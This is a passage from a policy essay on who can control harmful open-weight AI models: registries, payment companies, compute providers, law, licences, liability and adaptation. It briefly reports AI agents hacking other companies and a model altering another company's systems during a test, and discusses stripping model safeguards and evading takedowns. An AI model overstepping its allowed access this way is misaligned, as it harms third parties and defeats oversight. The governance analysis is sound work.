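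CivArchive links to most of these files on other sites rather than storing them itself. The linked files include 3,820 on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Because these files are concentrated on one site, Hugging Face could remove them even though it has no authority over CivArchive. It would first have to find them, which would be harder because 80% of the repositories had a blank description or none.

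Wang and colleagues propose that sites share the hashes of models they remove. A registry could then automatically block exact copies, even under a different name, but the shared list would need a separate entry for every altered version. Hashes also help people evade bans. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users can enter the hash of a deleted Civitai model on an archive site and get a link to a working copy.

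### How registries decide what to remove

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face began moderating models. In 2022 a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online but adding more warnings and removing the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. After a few days of discussion, staff blocked access completely.

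As the episode shows, a registry has milder options than removal. It can attach a warning to a model, switch off its demonstration, or require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading it. These measures add effort for users but leave the model available, and they suit cases where the evidence is incomplete.

It is difficult for a hosting site to decide which models to act against. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds for acting: what a model's maker intended, how people have misused it, and what it could be used for. Intent is the easiest to judge, because the site can read the model's description, but also the easiest to disguise. Evidence of misuse arrives late and usually from outside the site. Judging by potential use would require the site to test models, and almost any general-purpose model could do some harm.

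Hugging Face's policy mixes all three grounds, and outsiders cannot easily predict the result. Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that in October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models marketed for the same purpose stayed up, including one whose creators said they had tested it on producing ransomware. The company did not explain the difference. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. Its rules forbid models designed to break into computers, but a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for that.

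Enforcement is also weak where the harm is clearer. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% had any moderation.

In the example chain, the hobbyist's description mentions warmth and affection, so a moderator looking for harmful intent would let the companion model through. The parents' complaint would give the registry a different reason to act if it included the file's hash and a test conversation. The registry could then add a warning to the hobbyist's and converter's pages and link to the developer's corrected model. For an accidental defect, this might protect more people than deleting the pages, because an app maker who found a page missing wouldn't learn what was wrong with the file.

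A registry has more control when it also runs models for its users. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that such a service can monitor use much as an application maker can. The registry could filter messages or suspend accounts, but only for people who use the model on its servers.

### Pressure from payment companies

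Civitai, which sells memberships and a virtual currency for generating images, adopted its strictest rules after card payment processors threatened its income. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in spring 2025 the site banned several kinds of content, including depictions of self-harm, and made content based on real people harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May. Civitai then banned all models designed to imitate real people, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes to payment companies and new laws.

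The ban removed at least 50,000 models. However, Civitai had given uploaders a short period before deletion, which volunteers used to organise an archive. Hundreds of people joined a chat channel, and some shared software that could copy models to Hugging Face in batches. By July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models, roughly a tenth of the number deleted, under uninformative names such as "Test model", and the work was still going on. Giving notice is fair to people whose models are harmless, but it also gives everyone else time to make copies.

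The earlier rules had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that a large batch of harmful models from Civitai appeared on CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

Payment companies can act as controllers by restricting payments, which can change a large site's behaviour within weeks without a court order or technical access to the models. But they have little feedback about individual models, and they aim to protect their own business, which may not match the interests of the people at risk. They also have no leverage over a hobbyist who gives models away. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews research in which restrictions of this kind had little deterrent effect, because sites turned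 to other advertisers, cryptocurrency or payments made elsewhere.

In the example chain, a card company could quickly stop the companion app's subscriptions. If the card company asked for a check for users in crisis, the app's maker would therefore have a strong reason to add one. The card company might instead refuse to serve any companion apps, including those that already had good safeguards.

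### When computing providers can act

Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights. If each parameter takes up *b* bits, the memory in bytes is

number of parameters × b / 8.

Converters often reduce weights to about 4 bits each, so a billion parameters need about half a gigabyte.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What could hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
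| 120 billion | 60 GB | An expensive personal computer |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB, or 1.4 TB | A large server or several linked machines |

The last row is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, according to The Wire China. Its weights would fill at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, and a working system needs more memory for the conversation. A determined person could run it on less hardware by compressing it further or accepting very slow replies, but most users would have to rent computers or belong to an institution that owned them.

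This gives computing providers some control over the largest models and almost none over small ones. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which need only 1.5 to 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A companion app doesn't need a very capable model. The app maker in the example chain runs its compressed model on its own servers, so no computing provider could intervene.

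*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper on AI regulation, proposes that computing providers secure the systems they host, keep records that regulators can use, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Its main example was a US executive order with record-keeping requirements, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

How well a provider could perform these roles depends on what it sells. A company that rents out whole machines knows who is paying and how much computing they use. It normally does not see whether they are running Kimi K3 or a derivative without safeguards, or what they ask the model. Finding out would mean inspecting private work, and the paper identifies confidentiality as a central difficulty. Such a provider can therefore cut off a customer after a credible complaint but would struggle to discover the problem itself.

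A company that runs models and sells access to their outputs is much better able to prevent misuse, because it has the controls that a developer loses when it publishes the weights. Wang and colleagues found that one such company, Runware, offered 3,928 of the harmful image models they had identified. They recommend that these services check models before offering them and apply their own filters, which a model's maker cannot switch off.

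Some companies have a commercial reason not to restrict models. Garcia and colleagues describe Venice.ai, which sells access to models without safeguards and commissioned one from a well-known producer. Other accounts then made 73 compressed copies of it. A rule for companies that sell access would cover Venice.ai's own service but not the people running those copies at home.

### Whether the community could govern itself

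Control can come from a resource's users as well as from a company or a state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for long periods. In these systems, it was clear who belonged, members could see whether others kept the rules, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences.

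An open-weight ecosystem is weakest at controlling who takes part. Anyone can open an account, and anyone a registry bans can return under another name. Most producers in the 10a Labs study published only one model. Format converters are a more promising point of control because a few of them do much of the conversion and have reputations to protect. If the largest two or three agreed to run a refusal test before compressing a model, the test would cover a large share of new files without requiring any new authority.

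Uploads are easy to monitor because everyone can see them, and Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users. No one can see what happens on a private computer, and volunteers who archive banned models choose names that reveal nothing. If a hobbyist accidentally weakens a model's refusals, other members would notice only if they tested the model, even though the hobbyist isn't concealing anything.

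Registries can already impose graduated sanctions, from a warning label to closing an account, but exclusion does little to deter someone who has the files.

The larger problem is that a careless release mainly harms outsiders such as the teenager, who has no say in what the community does. Fishers have a reason to accept limits because taking too much leaves less for themselves and their neighbours, but copying a model uses nothing up.

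Its members can organise when something they value is at stake. The archivists divided up the work of saving banned models, built an index and shared tools. Wang and colleagues found four developers who punished unauthorised copying by filling their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, so that anyone who re-uploaded the text to a strictly moderated site risked having it removed. These efforts protected access to models and their makers' credit. A norm of testing refusals would need a comparable benefit for those who follow it, such as a badge that app makers look for or a higher place in search results.

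### Objections to control by intermediaries

Critics can point to considerable evidence that people move elsewhere. After MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images, closed in May 2025 when a service provider withdrew, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared activity in the relevant sections of three other sites with a forecast based on those sites' other pornographic sections. Activity was at or above the forecast on all three. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which followed a forum for sharing such images, also found that the models the forum's users relied on were difficult to remove permanently.

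The comparison shows that activity grew elsewhere, but not whether the total, including what the closed site had hosted, rose or fell. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill against such images a week earlier, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the two events. And the study concerns images and requests, which are easier to move than a registry's installation tools and search results. The effort of moving deters some people more than others. Someone determined to find a banned model will follow the archivists to an obscure page, while an app maker who wants a warm companion will probably choose the next model in the list. Alan Woodward, a security researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, similarly says that criminals can strip safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. Takedowns should therefore work better against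 careless use than against deliberate misuse, although nobody has measured the difference.

A second concern is that private companies would decide what people may say or build. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing the underlying software's licence, which forbade political use. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind the request to remove it. GitHub received similar demands from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently did not remove the files worldwide. A rule against dangerous models could give censors another pretext for demanding removals.

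Better procedures reduce this risk. In 2020 GitHub removed a popular video-downloading program at the music industry's request, then took legal advice, restored the program and set up a million-dollar fund to defend developers against similar demands. Registries could publish each complaint with the reason for their decision, and let uploaders appeal. Hugging Face publishes takedown requests, but it initially redacted the one about Xi. Payment companies generally offer model makers no such process, which is a good reason to prefer that registries decide.

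Broad takedowns would also hurt people with legitimate needs. About 16% of the applications in the 10a Labs study were security tools, and defenders need to study attacks. However, Hugging Face investigated its own security breach with GLM-5.2, an ordinary release, so that case supports keeping open models available more than it supports hosting versions without safeguards.

Removing whole accounts takes down the most unrelated models. In *Personal Merges*, Triangle104 also listed coding models and small general-purpose models from Microsoft and IBM. By the study's figures, about a quarter of the account's output, some 330 models, had nothing to do with removing safeguards. The third-largest converter hosts more than 26,000 models, so closing that account to remove 364 copies would take down over 25,000 others. Registries can avoid this by acting on individual files and closing accounts only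 when people repeatedly break clear rules.

The concentration that makes intermediaries useful as controllers also makes them powerful. Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia would pay $12.93 billion for the model registry, which then had over 3 million models and 18 million users. He promised to keep it open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia's chips. Even so, Nvidia would own the main place to find models while also selling much of the hardware for running them.

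Such ownership can undermine trust in safety decisions. In 2021, three years after Microsoft bought it, GitHub removed a researcher's code for exploiting flaws in Microsoft's email software. The removal had a safety reason, since hacking groups were already using the flaws. But publishing such code after a fix is normal practice in security research, and critics suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule aimed at attacks that use its own servers.

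Hugging Face would be just as powerful if it were left unmoderated, because it would still decide which models appear first in a search. A better safeguard is to divide moderation between an independent body, which could maintain the shared list of hashes and hear appeals, and the registries, which would each decide what to do about a listed file. A mistake or an abuse at one registry would then be easier to see and correct, though a model that only one registry removed would remain available from the others.

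## How law and licences assign responsibility

Registries, converters and payment companies mostly decide for themselves whether to restrict a model. A legislature can create a controller where there was none by requiring a named party to enforce a safety constraint. But a legal duty alone meets only some of Ashby's conditions for control, so the useful questions about any such law are whom it names, whether that party can act, and whether it can know when to act.

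### Many hands

When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action comes just before an accident may have had little say in the decisions that made it possible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and inadequate testing. Nissenbaum warned against concluding that nobody is accountable just because no single person is obviously at fault.

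In the example chain, the app maker could blame the hobbyist for weakening the model's refusals. The hobbyist could blame the developer for refusals that weakened so easily, and the developer could reply that it never offered the model to teenagers.

In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues that each party should be responsible for what it controls. He would hold developers responsible for training, testing and release; repositories for the information and file checks they provide; product builders for how they deploy a model; and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then injures someone.

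Who is responsible under the principle depends on when control is measured. Buytaert treats the release of a model's weights as a decision that the developer controls and must answer for. If only control at the time of the harm counted, a developer could escape responsibility by publishing its model's weights.

### What EU law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than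 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

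Engineers usually estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose the developer in the example chain trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, which makes the developer a provider but leaves the model well below the threshold for systemic risk.

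A developer that publishes such a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from three of the five duties: keeping documentation for the authorities, preparing it for other companies and appointing a representative. The other two concern copyright and training data, so the Act's model rules require almost no safety work from this developer. To qualify for the exemption, however, it must publish basic information about the model's capabilities and limitations, which an app maker could read.

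A developer loses the exemption by restricting the model to non-commercial use, requiring a separate licence from apps with many users, charging for access, or collecting users' personal data for anything except security. The licence can include reasonable safety terms, so the developer could probably forbid apps that encourage self-harm and still qualify. Models with systemic risk do not qualify under any licence.

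### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation can instead use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk.

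To reach the threshold, a fine-tuner would need about a third as much text as the original developer used, because fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged. For the hobbyist, that would be 5 trillion tokens. A large collection of affectionate dialogue might contain 10 million, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. In its longest attempts to restore dangerous knowledge, *Deep Ignorance* used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training.

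The threshold therefore measures how much work went into a modification and is a poor measure of its effect on safety. The European Commission accepts that few current modifications reach it, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is set so high to let most developers build on existing models without heavy paperwork. This is reasonable for the great majority of derivatives, which are harmless, and no regulator could supervise all of them. But it means that the hobbyist whose training weakened the refusals has no duties as a model provider.

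The Commission's reasoning puts some responsibility back on the original provider. It treats anyone who makes major changes to a systemic-risk model as a provider, partly because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, such as ordinary fine-tuning. However, only providers of models with systemic risk have to carry out a risk assessment that would cover these effects.

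### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require safety measures or a market recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

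These channels could supply some of the missing feedback, although the office may struggle to process it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. It is likely to concentrate on the largest companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

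In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power is much weaker against an open-weight model, because the provider could comply just by taking down its own files.

### A ban that applies to the product

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions, under which a provider breaks the law if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material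 from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Someone who merely uses an AI system breaks the law only by using it to produce such material.

The ban does well on all three questions. It holds whoever offers the system responsible, regardless of who trained the underlying model, and that provider can add filters or withdraw the product. The provider must anticipate foreseeable misuse and respond to reports, so it cannot excuse itself by saying it did not look for misuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

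The ban applies even to products that are given away. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's exemption for open-source AI systems does not extend to prohibited systems or to those that interact directly with people. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who uploads only a model file, because the ban concerns AI systems and a file usually needs other software before anyone can use it. The ban probably does not cover a developer whose model produces such images only after someone else has substantially altered it.

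### Disclosure and voluntary review in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of very large models to disclose safety risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the Act's threshold as 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. SB 53 places this duty on a party that knows its own model and can still change its plans before release. But the developer in the example chain would have to use about 140 times as much computation before the law applied to it.

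The US federal government runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models and has published little about it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. Congress has not made any such review mandatory.

MacCarthy thinks banning open models is a terrible idea but argues that they should undergo the same review as closed ones. He notes that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after an earlier, closed version had altered another company's systems during a test. Publishing the weights would not make the new version safer. He also argues that the government could enforce a ban on a model that failed its review, because most people get open models through hosting sites and cloud companies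 that US law can reach. This argument is more convincing for models that need a data centre than for small ones that run on a laptop.

US authorities can also act against individual products. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The city only had to identify who ran the websites and did not need to show that anyone controlled the models.

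### China's proposed tiers

China's existing rules mainly regulate services. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that measures adopted in 2023 require providers of generative AI services to use warnings, reduced functions or suspension to stop users from breaking the law. In the example chain, such a rule would apply to the app maker, who can see the conversations and close accounts.

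Chinese scholars have also proposed controls on releasing weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court.

| Tier | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | Developers register it with the authorities |
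| Strategic and frontier technology | Developers undergo a security assessment and export controls |
| Core technology that affects national security | Developers generally may not release it openly, or only within strict limits |

The proposal names the developer and applies before release, when the developer can still act. The security assessment would give the authorities information to base a decision on. As of August, the proposal had not become legislation, but state media had begun to explain it to the public, and the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

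China has reasons to keep allowing open releases, which help its companies win users abroad despite a shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers a model to design for. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might change the government's mind, though it could respond by requiring safeguards instead of stopping releases. He also suggests that officials expect US companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to react. Waiting in this way works only for models that Chinese companies have not yet released.

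These concerns are all about national security. A small companion model would probably fall into the lowest tier, where the authorities would learn from its registration that it existed but not that its refusals had weakened.

### Why licences are difficult to enforce

A developer can also try to assign responsibility privately, by attaching an acceptable use policy that forbids certain uses of its model. Klyman examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions, which varied widely between companies. The EU requires many developers to disclose these policies but not to enforce them.

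Developers of open-weight models would find this difficult. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that US copyright law probably does not protect model weights, which courts could regard as purely functional. A conventional open-source licence depends on copyright, so a developer without copyright may have nothing to license. The terms might still be a valid contract, but a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The app maker got its file from the converter and may never have seen the developer's terms. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure users notice them.

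The developer may also undermine its own policy by releasing its work under a popular software licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Chae and colleagues explain that these licences give everyone broad permission to use and modify the work. Someone accused of violating a separate policy can answer that the licence already allowed the use. Even a valid restriction does little if the developer cannot see who is breaking it, and the restriction is often missing from the public record after the work has been passed on once or twice.

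In 2024, Henderson and Lemley found no case in which a developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce terms restricting the use of its models, although people had openly used image models to make sexual images that the terms prohibited. A successful lawsuit could change the situation.

Some legislators rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to add hidden marks to AI-generated content and to make their licensees preserve the marking function. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled this function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the model is open-weight, the former licensee would still have a working copy.

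Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 to see what documentation people receive.

| Documentation | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Section or field about safety | 75.2% |
| Explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The researchers did not count Alibaba's usage policy in the last figure because neither the model cards nor the licences for its Qwen models mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including the policy would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, since a policy that users never see is unlikely to bind them or change what they do.

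The safety sections were often of little practical use. Many included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but did not describe what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. The researchers measured thoroughness by counting safety-related keywords, a crude method that is more likely to overrate vague documentation than to miss detailed documentation. The most downloaded models tend to come from established developers, so documentation for the average hobbyist's model is probably worse.

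Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, the source of its safety training and how its safeguards had failed in tests. They would combine it with a licence written for AI models that includes the acceptable use policy. The card would help the app maker more than the licence. If the hobbyist had to fill in a line about refusal tests, even "not tested" would be useful to the app maker, whether or not a court enforced the card or the licence.

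### EU law applied to the example chain

The table shows how the AI Act would probably treat each party if the companion app were available in the EU.

| Party | Position under the AI Act | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model, with the open-source exemption | Need not test whether refusals survive fine-tuning |
| Hobbyist | Not a provider, because the modification is too small | Need not repeat refusal tests or admit to skipping them |
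| Converter | Not a provider, because compression involves little or no training | Need not pass on corrections, and may be anonymous |
| Registry | Not the provider, because the uploader has that role | Need not test models or label defects |
| App maker | Provider of an AI system that talks to people | Need not check for users in crisis or install a correction |

The hobbyist has a second defence. Under the Act, a model reaches the market only through commercial activity, and giving away a hobby project probably doesn't count. Lowering the computing threshold alone would therefore probably not bring the hobbyist within the rules.

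If legislators imposed a duty on converters, anonymity would make it hard to enforce. Registries can suspend accounts, so a rule requiring registries to verify their largest uploaders would reach the few converters who produce most of the compressed files. It would not reach converters who moved to a host outside the EU. The Act covers foreign companies that place models on the EU market, but a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or money in the EU.

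Foreign developers can also shift responsibility to companies that build on their models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU is not the model's provider there. A company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead, and could then have to document training that it did not carry out and knows little about.

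The app maker is the party best able to protect the teenager, yet its clearest duty under the Act is only to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The teenager already knows that. The Act also prohibits systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it is uncertain whether this covers a companion that agrees with everything a user writes. The maker would have many more duties if the app counted as high-risk, but a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

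Legislators could close the most important gap by copying the structure of the nudification ban. The new rule would ban offering a companion app that foreseeably encourages users to self-harm, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards and fixes reported failures. The app maker could comply without help from the hobbyist or the converter, and a regulator could test the app without knowing which model it runs on.

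### Liability upstream or downstream

A fine under the AI Act does not compensate the teenager. Compensation falls under liability law, which the Commission's guidelines do not cover. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would probably protect the hobbyist and leave the app maker as the most obvious defendant.

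There are good reasons to make developers liable as well. A developer can test a model once for everyone who builds on it, whereas hundreds of app makers would each have to find the same flaw. The developer also usually has more money and expertise. Because it cannot recall the weights after release, the prospect of liability has to influence its decision beforehand. MacCarthy adds that publishing weights is a business decision and should not excuse a company from duties it would otherwise have.

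MacCarthy also answers the objection that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them. He replies that users can remove safeguards from closed models too, but this reply is weak because the provider of a closed model may notice and cut off their access. A better reply is that many users, like the hobbyist, never try to remove the safeguards.

Holding the original developer liable becomes harder to justify as others adapt a model and pass it on. The developer did not choose the audience, write the app's instructions or see the teenager's messages. If it had to pay for every harm caused by a derivative, it could not estimate the cost in advance and might stop publishing weights. Larger companies could bear that risk more easily, and Buytaert warns that rules only the largest developers can satisfy may protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

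Downstream liability gives the app maker a reason to test the exact file it runs, watch for dangerous conversations and choose suppliers who publish test results. This could create customer demand for tested models, which the hobbyist and the converter currently lack. It also lets the injured person sue someone directly connected to the harm. But the app maker may be a small foreign company that closes after the first lawsuit, and it cannot find every flaw in weights it did not train.

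The two forms of liability can work together. The teenager could claim the full amount from the app maker, which could then recover a share from the developer if the developer had neglected a reasonable precaution. Testing whether refusals survive harmless fine-tuning is a good candidate for such a precaution. Courts would need some agreement about which precautions are reasonable, and developers' practices do not yet provide it. Similarly, Nissenbaum called in 1996 for a clear standard of care for software and for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for defective consumer software.

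Neither rule helps if the app maker has no money and the developer took every reasonable precaution. Legislators could require companion apps to carry insurance before they accept customers, as many countries do with cars. Insurers would then press all makers of such apps for safety tests, not only those who chose to buy cover.

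## Protecting the people and systems that could be harmed

People outside a model's supply chain can sometimes prevent an injury, because a hazard leads to a loss only when conditions around the system are bad enough. For example, a government can limit how many people live downwind of a nuclear power plant and plan their evacuation, even though the plant's designers cannot control the wind. Similarly, a hospital cannot recall a model that helps criminals break into computers, but it can repair its own computers and practise working without them. Such precautions matter because insurance pays out only after someone is hurt, and a fine may never reach an app maker in another country.

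### Intervening after a capability has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this kind of protection adaptation. They describe a chain of five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has further effects. Filtering training data, delaying a release and removing files from a registry act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, after the capability exists and has spread. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret files and sell them to a foreign government.

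| Intervention | What it reduces | What the manufacturer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Make staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Defence | Initial harm, if someone tries | Train staff to spot such emails, and let very few people open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Further effects, if the attempt succeeds | Keep some false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful |

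The same categories apply to accidents. Bernardi and colleagues compare the approach with adapting to climate change, which complements cutting emissions but does not replace it.

These interventions appeal to a hazard analyst because it is clear who is responsible for each one. The manufacturer has a goal, can act on its own staff and computers, and can check its own records, so it can control its own exposure even though it does not control any model.

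### Software patching

Patching is a defence with two main controllers. A program's maker writes and distributes a fix, and the organisation that runs the program installs it. The maker learns about flaws from researchers, customers and its own tests, and the organisation can check which of its machines still run the old version. A browser update goes straight from the maker to the user, whereas the developer's correction in the example chain depended on a hobbyist and a converter.

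In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that society dealt with earlier waves of computer attacks by protecting vulnerable systems. When self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage, the response was to pay people who reported flaws, test software automatically and improve patching, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools have long searched for flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that teenagers were able to shut down major websites.

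AI has again made flaws easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Each flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

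Publishing a security fix can create danger because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using the open-weight model GLM-5.3. With only the information available at the time, the model broke into all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost over $100,000. Firefox issues updates weekly. If a fix became public a week before users received it, an attacker who needed two days would have five days left to exploit the flaw.

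In STPA's terms, the fix is a correct control action that becomes unsafe when the browser's maker publishes it too early. The maker can correct this timing without anyone else's agreement. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after similar spending, but the researchers do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models.

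Organisations that install updates late are harder to help. Kapoor and Narayanan single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. According to AISI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. The advice is sensible, but a small hospital may lack the staff and money to follow it.

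### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, a person with a model's instructions for making a biological weapon would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. They recommend making these obstacles harder to overcome, for example through better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also call for more rigorous screening.

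The controllers here are the companies that make DNA to order. A company that screens its orders compares each one with sequences known to be dangerous and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, it can ask questions, refuse the order or alert the authorities. It therefore has a chance to examine each request before fulfilling it, which a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The screening applies whether the customer got the idea from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

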